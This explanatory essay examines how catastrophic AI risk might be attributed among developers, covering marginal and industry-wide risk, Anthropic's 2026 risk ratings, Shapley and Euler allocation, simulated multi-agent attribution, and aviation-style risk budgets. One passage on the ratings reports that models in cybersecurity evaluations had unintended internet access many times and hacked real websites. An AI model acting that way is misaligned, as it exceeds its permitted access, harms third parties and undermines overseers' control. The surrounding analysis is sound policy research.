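For each threat, Anthropic's Risk Reports address marginal risk and what Anthropic calls "absolute" risk. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk there would be across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Despite a name that suggests a real-world total, the measure estimates the risk if every developer followed the same practices as one company. None of the eight rows in the example gives this figure. To calculate it for A's developer, an analyst would have to replace B, whose weights anyone can download, with another closed model that has A's monitoring and safeguards. The sum of different companies' figures also has no useful meaning. Suppose that two careful developers and a careless one together add 3 points of risk. If all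 three were careful, they would add 0.5 points, and if all three were careless, 3.5. The companies would correctly report 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, which sum to 4.5 rather than the actual 3.

The measure usefully stops a company from benefiting from its rivals' carelessness. When a careless developer releases a more dangerous model, a careful developer's marginal risk may fall because attackers have an easier option, but its industry-wide figure stays the same. In the example of the ten interchangeable models, each company would report 5 points on this measure instead of zero.

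But it can't show what a pause would achieve, and a careful company may report a low figure while the actual industry is dangerous. Someone also has to decide how many developers to imagine and how capable their models are. If every developer had models as strong as Anthropic's best, the world might have far more of the dangerous capability than it does now.

Anthropic also uses "absolute" in its policy for the risk that remains after its own mitigations. This risk covers only one company's systems, so it could be small even if the same practices at twenty companies would be dangerous.

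### The ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic gives its ratings in words rather than numbers. The summary of the February report gives one rating for each threat, without separate ratings for the two measures. The August ratings below come from published accounts of the second report.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models (in August, misalignment in high-stakes settings) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
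| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept the misalignment risk rating at "very low" but put the risk higher than for earlier models. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that incidents at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own past evaluations. The review found that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and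 hacked real websites in three incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still thought its arguments would probably support "very low", but he considers even "low" rather generous.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research, and found significant problems with its analytical rigour. This rating covers the threat that AI speeds up science and technology faster than society can handle. By August, Anthropic was also less sure of the rating, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes its explanation that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as staying at "low", so the company may have raised it from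 "very low" between the two reports.

In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". Anthropic runs classifiers, which are filters that block exchanges about making biological weapons, on its stronger models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on a body of contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Mowshowitz says the traffic involved roughly 50,000 people and was flagged for internal use. The filters were still off for this traffic when Anthropic made its February rating, and Anthropic did not know it.

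All of these changes came from new information about Anthropic's own models, tests and safeguards. None was made because a rival had released something better or worse, which would have changed the marginal risk. The published ratings therefore seem to describe Anthropic's own systems more than the difference between a world with those systems and a world without them.

Subtracting ratings like "low" from one another wouldn't give the marginal risk either. If the risk with Anthropic's models is "low" and the risk without them is also "low", the company might be adding almost none of that risk or almost all of it. Mowshowitz doubts that strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium" exist.

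Numerical estimates help only a little because their ranges are so wide. For novel weapons, he recounts, the August report puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.0005% for each actor, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.2%, 400 times as much. If a company's models raised the chance of success by half, they would add half of the true figure, so the estimate of the marginal risk would also span a factor of 400.

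### Before AI or after it

Marginal risk needs a baseline, and companies don't all use the same one. The researchers Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish a pre-AI baseline, where an attacker has only tools such as search engines and textbooks, from a post-AI baseline, where he also has the models already available. Either baseline can be the stricter one, though people often assume it is the pre-AI baseline because existing AI already supplies some of the help a new model offers. The pre-AI baseline is stricter for B, which adds 2 points to a world without AI and 1 point to a world with A and T. The post-AI baseline is stricter for T, which adds nothing to a world without AI and 3.5 points to a world with both models. The maker of a harness would therefore benefit from a pre-AI baseline, and most model developers would benefit from a post-AI one.

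A post-AI baseline also moves with each release. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 0.5 points of risk to the world as it stands, and ten releases each add 0.4. All ten pass, and the risk rises by 4 points. Critics compare this to the frog that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly. Competition makes the problem worse, since each company's release becomes part of the baseline for the next company's, and no single company has to add much risk. If the rule compared every release with the world before all ten, it would block the second, which would bring the total to 0.8 points.

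Some companies have fixed the date of the baseline for certain thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judged whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Similarly, the novel weapons threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers models that could replace scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by Anthropic or anyone else don't raise the baseline.

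But a fixed baseline can become outdated. If widely available free software eventually offers the same help as a new model, the model may still count as dangerous compared with 2023, even though withholding it would protect nobody. A fixed baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has brought, while a moving baseline is better for judging what one more release would change. A company could report both, and a large gap between them would suggest that small increases had added up.

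### When a rival goes first

Some safety frameworks let a developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors do, so the requirements can change as the baseline moves. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser on this point. The company's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

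Anthropic sets conditions on its use of this argument. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high but justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. In February, Anthropic rated all four threats low or very low, so on its own assessment these conditions did not apply.

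OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above its rival's limits how far they can fall, but that limit still depends on the least careful developer. Anthropic's rule sets no such limit and relies on publicity and a second decision by people further from the commercial pressure. Both rules assume that a company can tell how dangerous its rivals' systems are, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which competitive situation it is in. Its August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, and other developers may have similar models that nobody outside has seen.

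A deeper problem is that this approach takes rivals' models as given. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is fair for open weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but less obviously fair for a model that a competitor is still training, partly because Anthropic's own releases may affect what that competitor builds. The August report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, lists several ways Anthropic speeds up others: competitors train models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their own development, Anthropic's research findings spread, and its successes attract investment to the whole field.

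This can change the result a good deal. Suppose that without A there would have been only a 50% chance of anyone building B. With all three products, the added risk is still 6 points. Without A, it is 4 points if B exists and zero if it doesn't, because T alone is harmless, so the average is 2 points. A's marginal risk is therefore 4 points, twice the 2 points it would be if B were certain to be built.

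A developer can also reduce risk by influencing its rivals. Anthropic hopes to improve the industry's practices through its example, technical work and advocacy. If A's developer had persuaded B's to adopt better safeguards, and B and T therefore added 4 points instead of 7, A's presence would lower the risk by 1 point. Nobody has measured developers' good or bad influence on rivals well, and much of the evidence for good influence comes from the companies that would benefit from it. A developer that counts its good influence should also count its bad influence.

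Marginal risks do sum to the total if each product counts only for the risk it added when it was released. If A came first, then B, then T, their shares are 2, 0.5 and 3.5, which sum to 6. But if B had come before A, B's share would be 2 and A's would be 0.5, even though the three products and their total risk would be the same. When models can replace each other, this method favors companies that release later by assigning them a smaller share of the risk.

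## Dividing the total by a fixed rule

Averaging the shares over every possible order of release removes the advantage of coming late. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). It is the best known of several rules whose shares always add up to the total.

Having the shares add up to the total matters when they determine what companies pay. If a government charged each AI company for the risk its model adds when counted last, it would collect nothing from the ten companies with interchangeable models, even though those models together add 5 points of risk. In the world with A, B and T, it would charge for 6.5 points when the products add only 6. A fixed total also gives companies a reason to check each other's figures, because any company that gets its own share reduced raises someone else's.

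### The Shapley value

A, B and T can arrive in six different orders. The table gives the points of risk that each product adds when it arrives.

| Order of arrival | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, T | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A, T, B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, T | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B, T, A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T, A, B | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| T, B, A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

Every row sums to 6, so the averages do too. In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ products and $v(S)$ the risk that a set $S$ of them adds above the baseline. The share of product $i$ is

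$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A arrives first in a third of the orders, second after B in a sixth, second after T in a sixth, and last in a third. A's share is therefore $\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac16\cdot 0.5+\tfrac16\cdot 5+\tfrac13\cdot 2=2.25$.

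People trust this average more than other averages because it is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total, $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if two products add the same risk to every set that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- Null player: if a product adds nothing to any set, its share is zero.
- Linearity: if the total is the sum of two risks $v$ and $w$, each product's share is the sum of its shares of the two, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

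Shapley himself used three axioms because his version of efficiency also covers null players, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* sets out. Linearity is useful when analysts disagree. If two of them fill in the eight rows differently, averaging their tables and then dividing the result gives the same shares as dividing each table and then averaging the shares. Linearity also lets a company add its share of the expected harm from cyberattacks to its share of the expected harm from pandemics. The company can't add its shares of the separate catastrophe probabilities to get its share of the probability of at least one catastrophe, because that probability is not the sum of the separate ones.

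The axioms leave only one possible answer because they determine how to divide each part of the table. Any table of this kind is a sum of single contributions and interaction terms. Alone, A adds 2, B adds 2 and T adds 0. The overlap between A and B subtracts 1.5, combining A with T adds 3, and combining B with T adds 2. These sum to 7.5, so the three-way term must be −1.5 to bring the total to 6. Linearity lets us divide each term separately. Each term is split equally among the products in it, because it depends equally on all of them, and other products get none. A's share is then $2-0.75+1.5-0.5$, which is 2.25 again.

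The Shapley value splits the risk from each interaction equally among the products involved, without determining which one is responsible. A model and its harness therefore each get half of the added risk from combining them. *The Shapley Value*, from a course by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that produces nothing unless every member takes part. Each member's marginal contribution is then the whole amount, and the obvious way to make the shares add up to that amount is to split it equally.

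Of the ten interchangeable models, the first to arrive adds 5 points and the rest add nothing. Each has a one in ten chance of coming first, so each gets half a point. This seems to describe their joint effect better than ten zeros would. SaferAI applied the same rule to the steps of an attack, but here the shares belong to products, and so to the companies that make them.

A share can also be negative. If a defensive tool lowered the risk by 1 point in every combination, its share would be −1, the other shares would stay at 2.25, 1.75 and 2.00, and the total would be 5. In percentage terms, A, B and T would then account for 120% of the risk.

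### Euler allocation and expected shortfall

A bank with thousands of loans can't examine every combination of them. It can estimate how its risk would change if one kind of loan grew slightly, and a method called Euler allocation turns those estimates into shares. Let $x_i$ be the bank's exposure to source $i$, such as the money it has lent to one industry, and let $R$ be its total risk. The method works if doubling every exposure doubles the risk, or more generally if $R(\lambda x)=\lambda R(x)$ for every positive $\lambda$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda=1$ gives

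$$R(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term on the right is one source's share, and the shares sum to the total without any adjustment.

Expected shortfall, a common measure of extreme losses, has the required property. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If a source's losses all grew by 1%, expected shortfall would grow by 1% of that source's average loss in those cases, as long as the same cases remained the worst. A source's share is therefore its average loss in those cases.

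Suppose analysts simulate 100 equally likely years with three AI products. A chatbot causes $2 billion of fraud every year. A coding agent and an open-weight model cause losses only in the five worst years. The table gives losses in billions of dollars.

| Year | Chatbot | Coding agent | Open-weight model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
| Second worst | 2 | 50 | 8 | 60 |
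| Third worst | 2 | 28 | 10 | 40 |
| Fourth worst | 2 | 0 | 28 | 30 |
| Fifth worst | 2 | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Average of these five | 2 | 20 | 28 | 50 |
| Average of all 100 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

The chatbot accounts for 45% of the expected loss but only 4% of the expected shortfall. A regulator worried about ordinary fraud would start with the chatbot, while one worried about disasters would start with the open-weight model, which accounts for 56% of the shortfall. That share is sensitive to the cutoff, though. If the regulator looked at only the worst 1% of years, it would be 90% and would depend on a single imagined scenario.

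The method also assumes that analysts can divide the loss within each scenario. If a gang runs the open-weight model inside a harness and uses the coding agent to write its malicious software, the damage doesn't clearly belong in any one column of the table. The Shapley calculation avoids this step because it compares the totals of whole worlds. Expected shortfall is more useful when the products cause separate losses and analysts only need to know which one contributes most in a bad year.

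### What a model's exposure would be

A bank can measure its exposure by the money it has lent, and doubling the number of similar loans roughly doubles the losses in each scenario. An AI company could measure exposure in several ways, such as by users, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or agent-hours (the time AI agents spend working).

None of these measures clearly scales with catastrophic risk. Ten million more students on a chatbot would hardly change the number of people trying to make a biological weapon with it. Tokens measure how much work a model does, but a million tokens of customer service carry less risk than a thousand tokens that solve an attacker's last remaining problem. Nobody can count the users of a model that people run on their own machines.

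Agent-hours fit better when the danger comes from the AI system itself, since each hour is another opportunity for it to do damage. But an hour with access to a company's research code can carry as much risk as many hours spent booking restaurants. Copies of one model may also share the same flaw, in which case the first thousand hours could carry most of the risk and the next thousand could add very little. Fraud is the easiest case for a fixed rule because its losses plausibly rise with the number of criminals using a model and the number of attempts they make.

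Even a well-chosen exposure may fail the doubling condition. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, the chance of at least one serious harm in the year was 63%. Two billion conversations would raise it to 86% rather than double it to 126%. If two models have half a billion conversations each, Euler allocation gives each of them about 18 percentage points, so the shares sum to 37% instead of 63%. The shares can also sum to more than the actual risk. If the danger comes from pairs of agents interacting, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and the shares sum to about twice the actual risk.

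A related method avoids this problem. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one matters. Their approach lets every exposure grow together from zero to its real size and adds up each source's effect along the way:

$$\phi_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}(\tau x)\,d\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the fraction of its real size that each exposure has reached. The shares sum to the total for any smooth risk measure that starts at zero. In the example of the conversations, each model now gets half of the 63%. When the doubling condition does hold, the derivative stays the same along the whole path and the formula gives the Euler shares. This repairs the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to count as exposure.

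### Simulated groups of agents

Researchers have begun to apply these rules to groups of AI agents, where they can test a share by changing what an agent did. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, used three simulators in which an LLM controls each agent. In a small economy, ten agents decide whether to work and how much to spend, and the risk is the volatility of inflation. In a stock market, ten agents trade ten indices, and the risk is the volatility of prices. On a social network, 20 agents post and react to posts, and the risk is how far apart their opinions spread. They ran each simulator with five LLMs and, for each pairing of simulator and LLM, analysed five runs in which the risk passed a threshold set by experts.

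Each player in their Shapley calculation is one agent's action at one step. A typical run of the economy has about 340 actions. To remove an action, the team replaced it with a safe one that experts had chosen, such as holding shares instead of trading, and reran the simulation. Trying every combination of 340 actions would be impossible, so they sampled 1,000 random orders. In a version with only 20 actions, where they could calculate the exact values, the sampled shares had nearly the same proportions as the exact ones.

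Because the shares add up, Tang and colleagues could total them by time, agent and type of behaviour. In the economy, the risk usually formed long before the crisis. With four of the five LLMs, actions in roughly the first third of the run were enough, on average, to account for 90% of the threshold. In the market and on the social network, most of the risk usually appeared just before the event. A few types of behaviour, such as trading particular indices, contributed most of the risk.

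They also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, but their numbers support this less well. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent has an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. Their average scores range from 0.33 to 0.61. Ten agents would score 0.4 if six of them shared the whole risk equally, so a score in this range doesn't always mean that a small subset is responsible.

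To test whether the shares identified the right actions, the team replaced the three or ten actions with the highest shares and measured how much the risk fell. They compared the result with random choice, two methods that ask an LLM to assign blame, and AgenTracer, which estimates each agent's contribution from altered runs. Choosing actions by Shapley value reduced the risk most in 24 of 30 comparisons, and AgenTracer did best in the other six. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten actions cut the risk by 45%, compared with 27% for AgenTracer and 8% for random choice. But with Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three raised the risk by 32%, and every other method raised it more.

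When Tang and colleagues replaced an action, they left all the actions they kept unchanged, so a trader would still sell in response to a panic that no longer happened. This limits what the shares mean. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a more realistic procedure for teams of LLM agents. It replays the original run until the removed agent's first turn, and from then on the remaining agents write new messages. They have not tested it, and it would need many more LLM calls.

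*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Aumann–Shapley method to much larger groups. The researchers write the group's risk or activity as a formula and calculate its derivatives, so they don't need reruns. For a million users, this takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for sampled Shapley values on the same computer.

The million agents in the title are real users of the social network Bluesky, not AI systems. The data cover 1.67 million users over 14 days in April 2026 and describe each by their followers, their posts on a topic and the replies they received. The largest simulation had 1,000 agents and used an LLM only to write some of its starting material. In two smaller simulations with LLM agents, the method ranked agents in much the same order as sampled Shapley values did. In a simulated economy of ten agents, the two methods put about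 90% of pairs of agents in the same order.

The main result is that the shares depend on which users are sampled. For a topic called Mythos and one measure of the attention it attracted, the 1% of users with the most followers had 3.7% of the total, the next 9% had 19.9%, and everyone else had 76.4%. When the researchers repeated the calculation on 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, as a small study might do, the top two groups' combined share rose from 24% to 48%. The top group's share rose in all 20 combinations of five topics and four measures.

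The paper proves that a single correction factor can always fix this when the measure is a plain average over individuals, and it gives examples of other measures for which no such factor exists. No single factor works in the three-product example either. If an analyst has data on only A and B, each product gets 1.25 of the 2.5 points. When T is included, A gets 2.25 and B gets 1.75, because T works better with A. Shares calculated for the few companies that publish data therefore can't simply be scaled to the whole industry.

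The choice of measure also makes a large difference. Across all users, the bottom 90% accounted for 82.7% of a simple average of activity but only 48.1% of its variance. The baseline matters too, as it does for marginal risk. Measuring from zero and from the average user gave almost identical rankings. But measuring from each user's first day gave a ranking that agreed with the zero-baseline ranking on only about 54% of pairs, little better than chance.

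All of this is possible in a simulator because its operator can save the starting conditions, change one action and rerun the simulation many times. Nobody can rerun 2026 without a particular open-weight model. Deleting every copy now would not recreate the conditions without it, because attackers would keep what they had learned from it and rival companies would keep the products they had built in response.

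### Combinations nobody has seen

Each added product doubles the number of combinations, so $n$ products have $2^n$. Three products have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and fifty have about a quadrillion. Sampling solves most of the computing problem when a risk model can estimate the risk for each combination automatically, as the simulations show. It helps less when people have to make the estimates. The cybersecurity experts in SaferAI's study each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, and repeating that for every combination of ten products would require 51,200 from each expert.

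More computing power can't determine the risk in a world that never existed. In the example, the current world has A, B and T, but B's share also depends on the risk in a world with only A and T. If the analyst estimated that risk at 4 points above the baseline instead of 5, A's share would fall from 2.25 to 2.08 and B's would rise from 1.75 to 2.08. The total would still be 6, but B's developer would owe more because of a disputed estimate of the risk without B.

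Estimating marginal risk also requires unobserved worlds, as defenders of the rule can point out. But measuring the risk A adds when it comes last requires only one of them, while the Shapley value requires nearly all. Analysts can vary the numbers in a risk model to see which shares change little. Where the shares change a lot, a range would show the uncertainty better than a figure with two decimals.

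Some combinations may also be unrealistic. If developers build harnesses only after there is a model to put in them, the two orders that start with T cannot occur. Averaging over the other four gives 1.625 for A, 1.375 for B and 3 for T. Leaving out the two orders moves a sixth of the total risk from the models to the harness. The choice to leave them out depends on whether the rule should follow the history of the industry.

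### Equal shares and unequal blame

The Shapley value's symmetry rule gives equal shares to products that add the same risk to every combination, whatever their makers knew or intended. Two such models get equal shares even if one developer hid a test that revealed a danger and the other had no way to discover it. A court would probably treat the two developers differently.

Weighted versions of the rule can split interactions unequally. If each model counted twice as much as the harness, A would get 2.65, B about 1.98 and T about 1.37. The shares still add up to 6, and the weights can reflect the view that model developers have more control over the danger. But the weights then depend on a judgement about responsibility, and nothing in the table of eight worlds can justify them.

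Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, uses the Shapley value to estimate how much of their income AI companies deserve. He separates what a company adds to its model from what others supplied, including public data and algorithms, and concludes that the deserved part is plausibly small. The same division applied to risk would assign part of A's 2.25 points to the people whose writing was used to train it, though few would say that those people should pay for a cyberattack. Mulligan's argument for taxing AI companies also relies on a moral principle, that people should get what they deserve.

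Yang and colleagues use different rules for credit and blame. When a team of agents succeeds, they divide the score among the agents with the Shapley value. A failed run scores zero, which leaves no credit to divide, so they look for the first error instead, penalising harmful steps and rewarding attempts at repair. They do this to train agents, but an accident investigator might also care more about which agent made the first mistake than about a Shapley value averaged over teams that never worked together.

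A Shapley share also doesn't predict how much the risk would fall if a product disappeared. The last-in figures are better for that. If a government could ban only one product and used the shares to choose, it would ban A and lower the risk by 2 points, even though banning T would lower it by 3.5.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". It is therefore a reasonable forecast of what a product will add to the total for someone who has no idea which other products will exist. Regulators usually know much of this already, and when deciding about one product they can directly compare the world with and without it. The case for a fixed rule is stronger when many companies have to share one bill, such as the cost of an insurance fund or a monitoring agency, and nobody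 is proposing to remove any of the companies.

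## Sharing out a tolerable total

A regulator can also choose how much total risk is tolerable and give each source a limit in advance. These limits form a risk budget. This approach avoids having to work out how the existing risk divides, and an assessor can check one company's product without analysing everyone else's. But the limits keep the total tolerable only if they add up properly, which depends on whether the sources fail independently, fail together or combine to cause harms that none of them could cause alone.

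### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known risk budget comes from aviation. Under rule 25.1309, the worse the effect of a failure on a large aircraft, the less likely the failure must be. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators, put numbers on this principle in *System Design and Analysis*, its guidance for engineers. The guidance starts from the historical record, in which aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Problems with the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours.

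That target was hard to apply, because nobody could tell whether a design met it until they had analysed all of its systems together. JAA therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. (A failure condition is an effect on the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all steering, rather than a broken part.) Each condition gets an equal share of the target:

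$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

An engineer can now check one condition at a time against a limit of one in a billion, but this method relies on a guess about how many conditions there are. If a design has 300 such conditions and each only just meets its limit, the total is three times the target. Equal shares also ignore cost, so a condition that is cheap to prevent gets the same limit as an expensive one.

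The historical rate is less certain than the derivation suggests. According to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, there were roughly four accidents per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. By that figure, the target for systems required a fourfold improvement, whereas JAA describes it as holding new aircraft to the existing rate. In either case, somebody had to decide how much risk to accept, and the accident record could only inform that decision.

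A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights can't show that a design meets the limit. Engineers instead calculate the design's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Two independent control systems that each fail about once in 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a fire destroys both systems once every ten million hours, the true rate is about 100 times the limit. JAA tells engineers to look for such common causes, including fires, bursting engine parts, loss of power and human error. As a safeguard that needs no probabilities, it also says designers should assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft should still be able to land.

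Regulators don't use the budget where they can't estimate the probabilities. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment because too many different events can lead to an evacuation. The agency accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The Joint Aviation Authorities make a similar exception for software because nobody can count the errors that remain after testing, so developers of aircraft software follow a standard for how they write and check it. The software exception is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the method for AI, because an AI model is software with faults that are even harder to count.

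### Dividing 10% among developers

Suppose that a government decides to tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from all AI developers over some period. The figure is only for illustration and is far higher than most people would accept. If $n$ developers have equal and independent risks, each may carry

$$r=1-(1-0.10)^{1/n}.$$

For three developers this is about 3.5% each, and for ten it is about 1.05%. The limits change if the developers' failures are linked.

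| Developers | Limit if no two ever fail in the same period | Limit if they fail independently | Limit if they all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33% | 3.45% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.05% | 10% |

In the last column, every developer may carry the full 10%, because one shared flaw causes all the catastrophes, so either all ten developers fail or none do. The developers might, for example, all rely on the same training method and discover too late that it doesn't work on very capable models.

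A government that doesn't know how developers' failures are linked can divide the tolerable total by the number of developers. The probability that at least one event happens is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so a limit of 1% for each of ten developers keeps the total at or below 10% however the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, this limit is only slightly stricter than necessary, because each developer could be allowed about 1.05%. If the developers would all fail together, the same limit keeps the total to 1%, which is ten times stricter than the government intended.

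Simple division fails when harm depends on products from more than one developer. If a catastrophe can happen only when one company's model runs in another company's harness, neither company might count that risk in its own 1%. The government would have to assign the risk to one of them, count it against both, or set aside part of the 10% for it.

Each company's limit has to fall when a new one enters. A fourth independent developer would lower it from 3.45% to 2.60%, even for companies that have changed nothing. A government could hold some of the total in reserve for newcomers, but existing companies would then face tighter limits before any newcomer arrived. Under equal limits, a company could also get a second allowance by splitting in two. Limits in proportion to size would remove that incentive, but they require a measure of exposure, and users, tokens and agent-hours are all poor measures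 of catastrophic risk.

Checking compliance would be the hardest part. Anthropic's own figures for novel weapons implied a range whose top was 400 times its bottom. If an assessor's estimate for a company runs from 0.05% to 20%, a limit of 1% falls inside the range, and the assessor can't tell whether the company has met it. The government then has to decide who bears the burden of proof. It can require companies to show that even the top of the range is below the limit, but that might stop all of them. If assessors instead have to show that the bottom is above the limit before a company is stopped, the rule might not stop any.

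### Capping each company's risk

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a worked example of a system that limits each company's risk. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the example's figures in an economic model of competition between AI developers.

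These figures are illustrative. Gan describes them as judgments rather than estimates, treats 75% as the top of a range, and repeats the analysis with a full-speed risk of 25%, which the caps reduce to 10%. The economic model does not confirm that caps would work, because Gan chose its value for how quickly safety research reduces danger so that the model would reproduce the 40%.

The example shows how a cap on each company relates to the total. If the three companies' risks are equal and independent, a total of 75% means about 37% for each company, and a total of 40% means about 16%. All three companies could cut their risk by more than half and still leave the total at 40%, which hardly anyone would call tolerable.

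Gan's results are relevant to what a cap should cover. In the model, developers race because each wants to win a commercial prize and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When one rule sets the same research pace for all three developers, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If they keep racing but must each devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, it falls only to about 54%. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

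All of this assumes that the danger ends when the transition does and that extra months of safety research help a great deal. If less is learned in those months, slowing down would help less and could even add risk by prolonging the dangerous period. But the comparison suggests that a limit covering only safeguards might miss much of the risk, because speed also contributes to it. Gan makes this criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

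### Budgets inside one AI system

An organisation can also divide a risk budget among the parts of one system. Banerjee and Raju propose a monitoring system, CENTRY, that sets separate limits for datasets, hardware and models. The monitored system is acceptable only if each of the three stays within its own limit, and spare room in one can't make up for an excess in another. With limits of 3, 2 and 2 units of expected harm, a system with estimated risks of 4, 1 and 1 fails, although its total of 6 is below the combined limit of 7.

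This split is operational rather than causal. It leaves out human oversight, outside tools and the setting in which people use the AI, though Banerjee and Raju suggest adding these later. A harness or a deployment channel therefore has no limit of its own. They also show that if interactions add at most $\varepsilon$ to the sum of the parts, the total risk stays below the three limits combined plus $\varepsilon$, but somebody still has to find a value for $\varepsilon$.

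CENTRY would monitor only an AI system's inputs and outputs. At each step it would predict the next exchange, measure how surprising the real one is, and estimate which of the three parts might explain the difference. It would then choose an intervention and update its own parameters. It would learn what different faults look like by training on a database of past cases in which investigators had evidence for the cause.

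In the paper's worked example, a clinician asks a medication assistant about taking two drugs together, and the assistant replies that no special review is needed. CENTRY had given such a confident, unsourced answer a probability of only 4%, so it flags the exchange. It then rates the risk from the dataset at 0.977 (threshold 0.3), from the hardware at 0.011 (threshold 0.2) and from the model at 0.036 (threshold 0.2). Because the dataset rating exceeds its threshold, CENTRY disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence. The predicted dataset rating then falls to about 0.02.

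Each of the three ratings is a separate probability that the hidden risk level of one part is above zero. All three could therefore be high at once, and they are not shares of the risk even though they happen to sum to about 1.02. The dataset's rating of 0.977 also doesn't measure how much harm the dataset might do.

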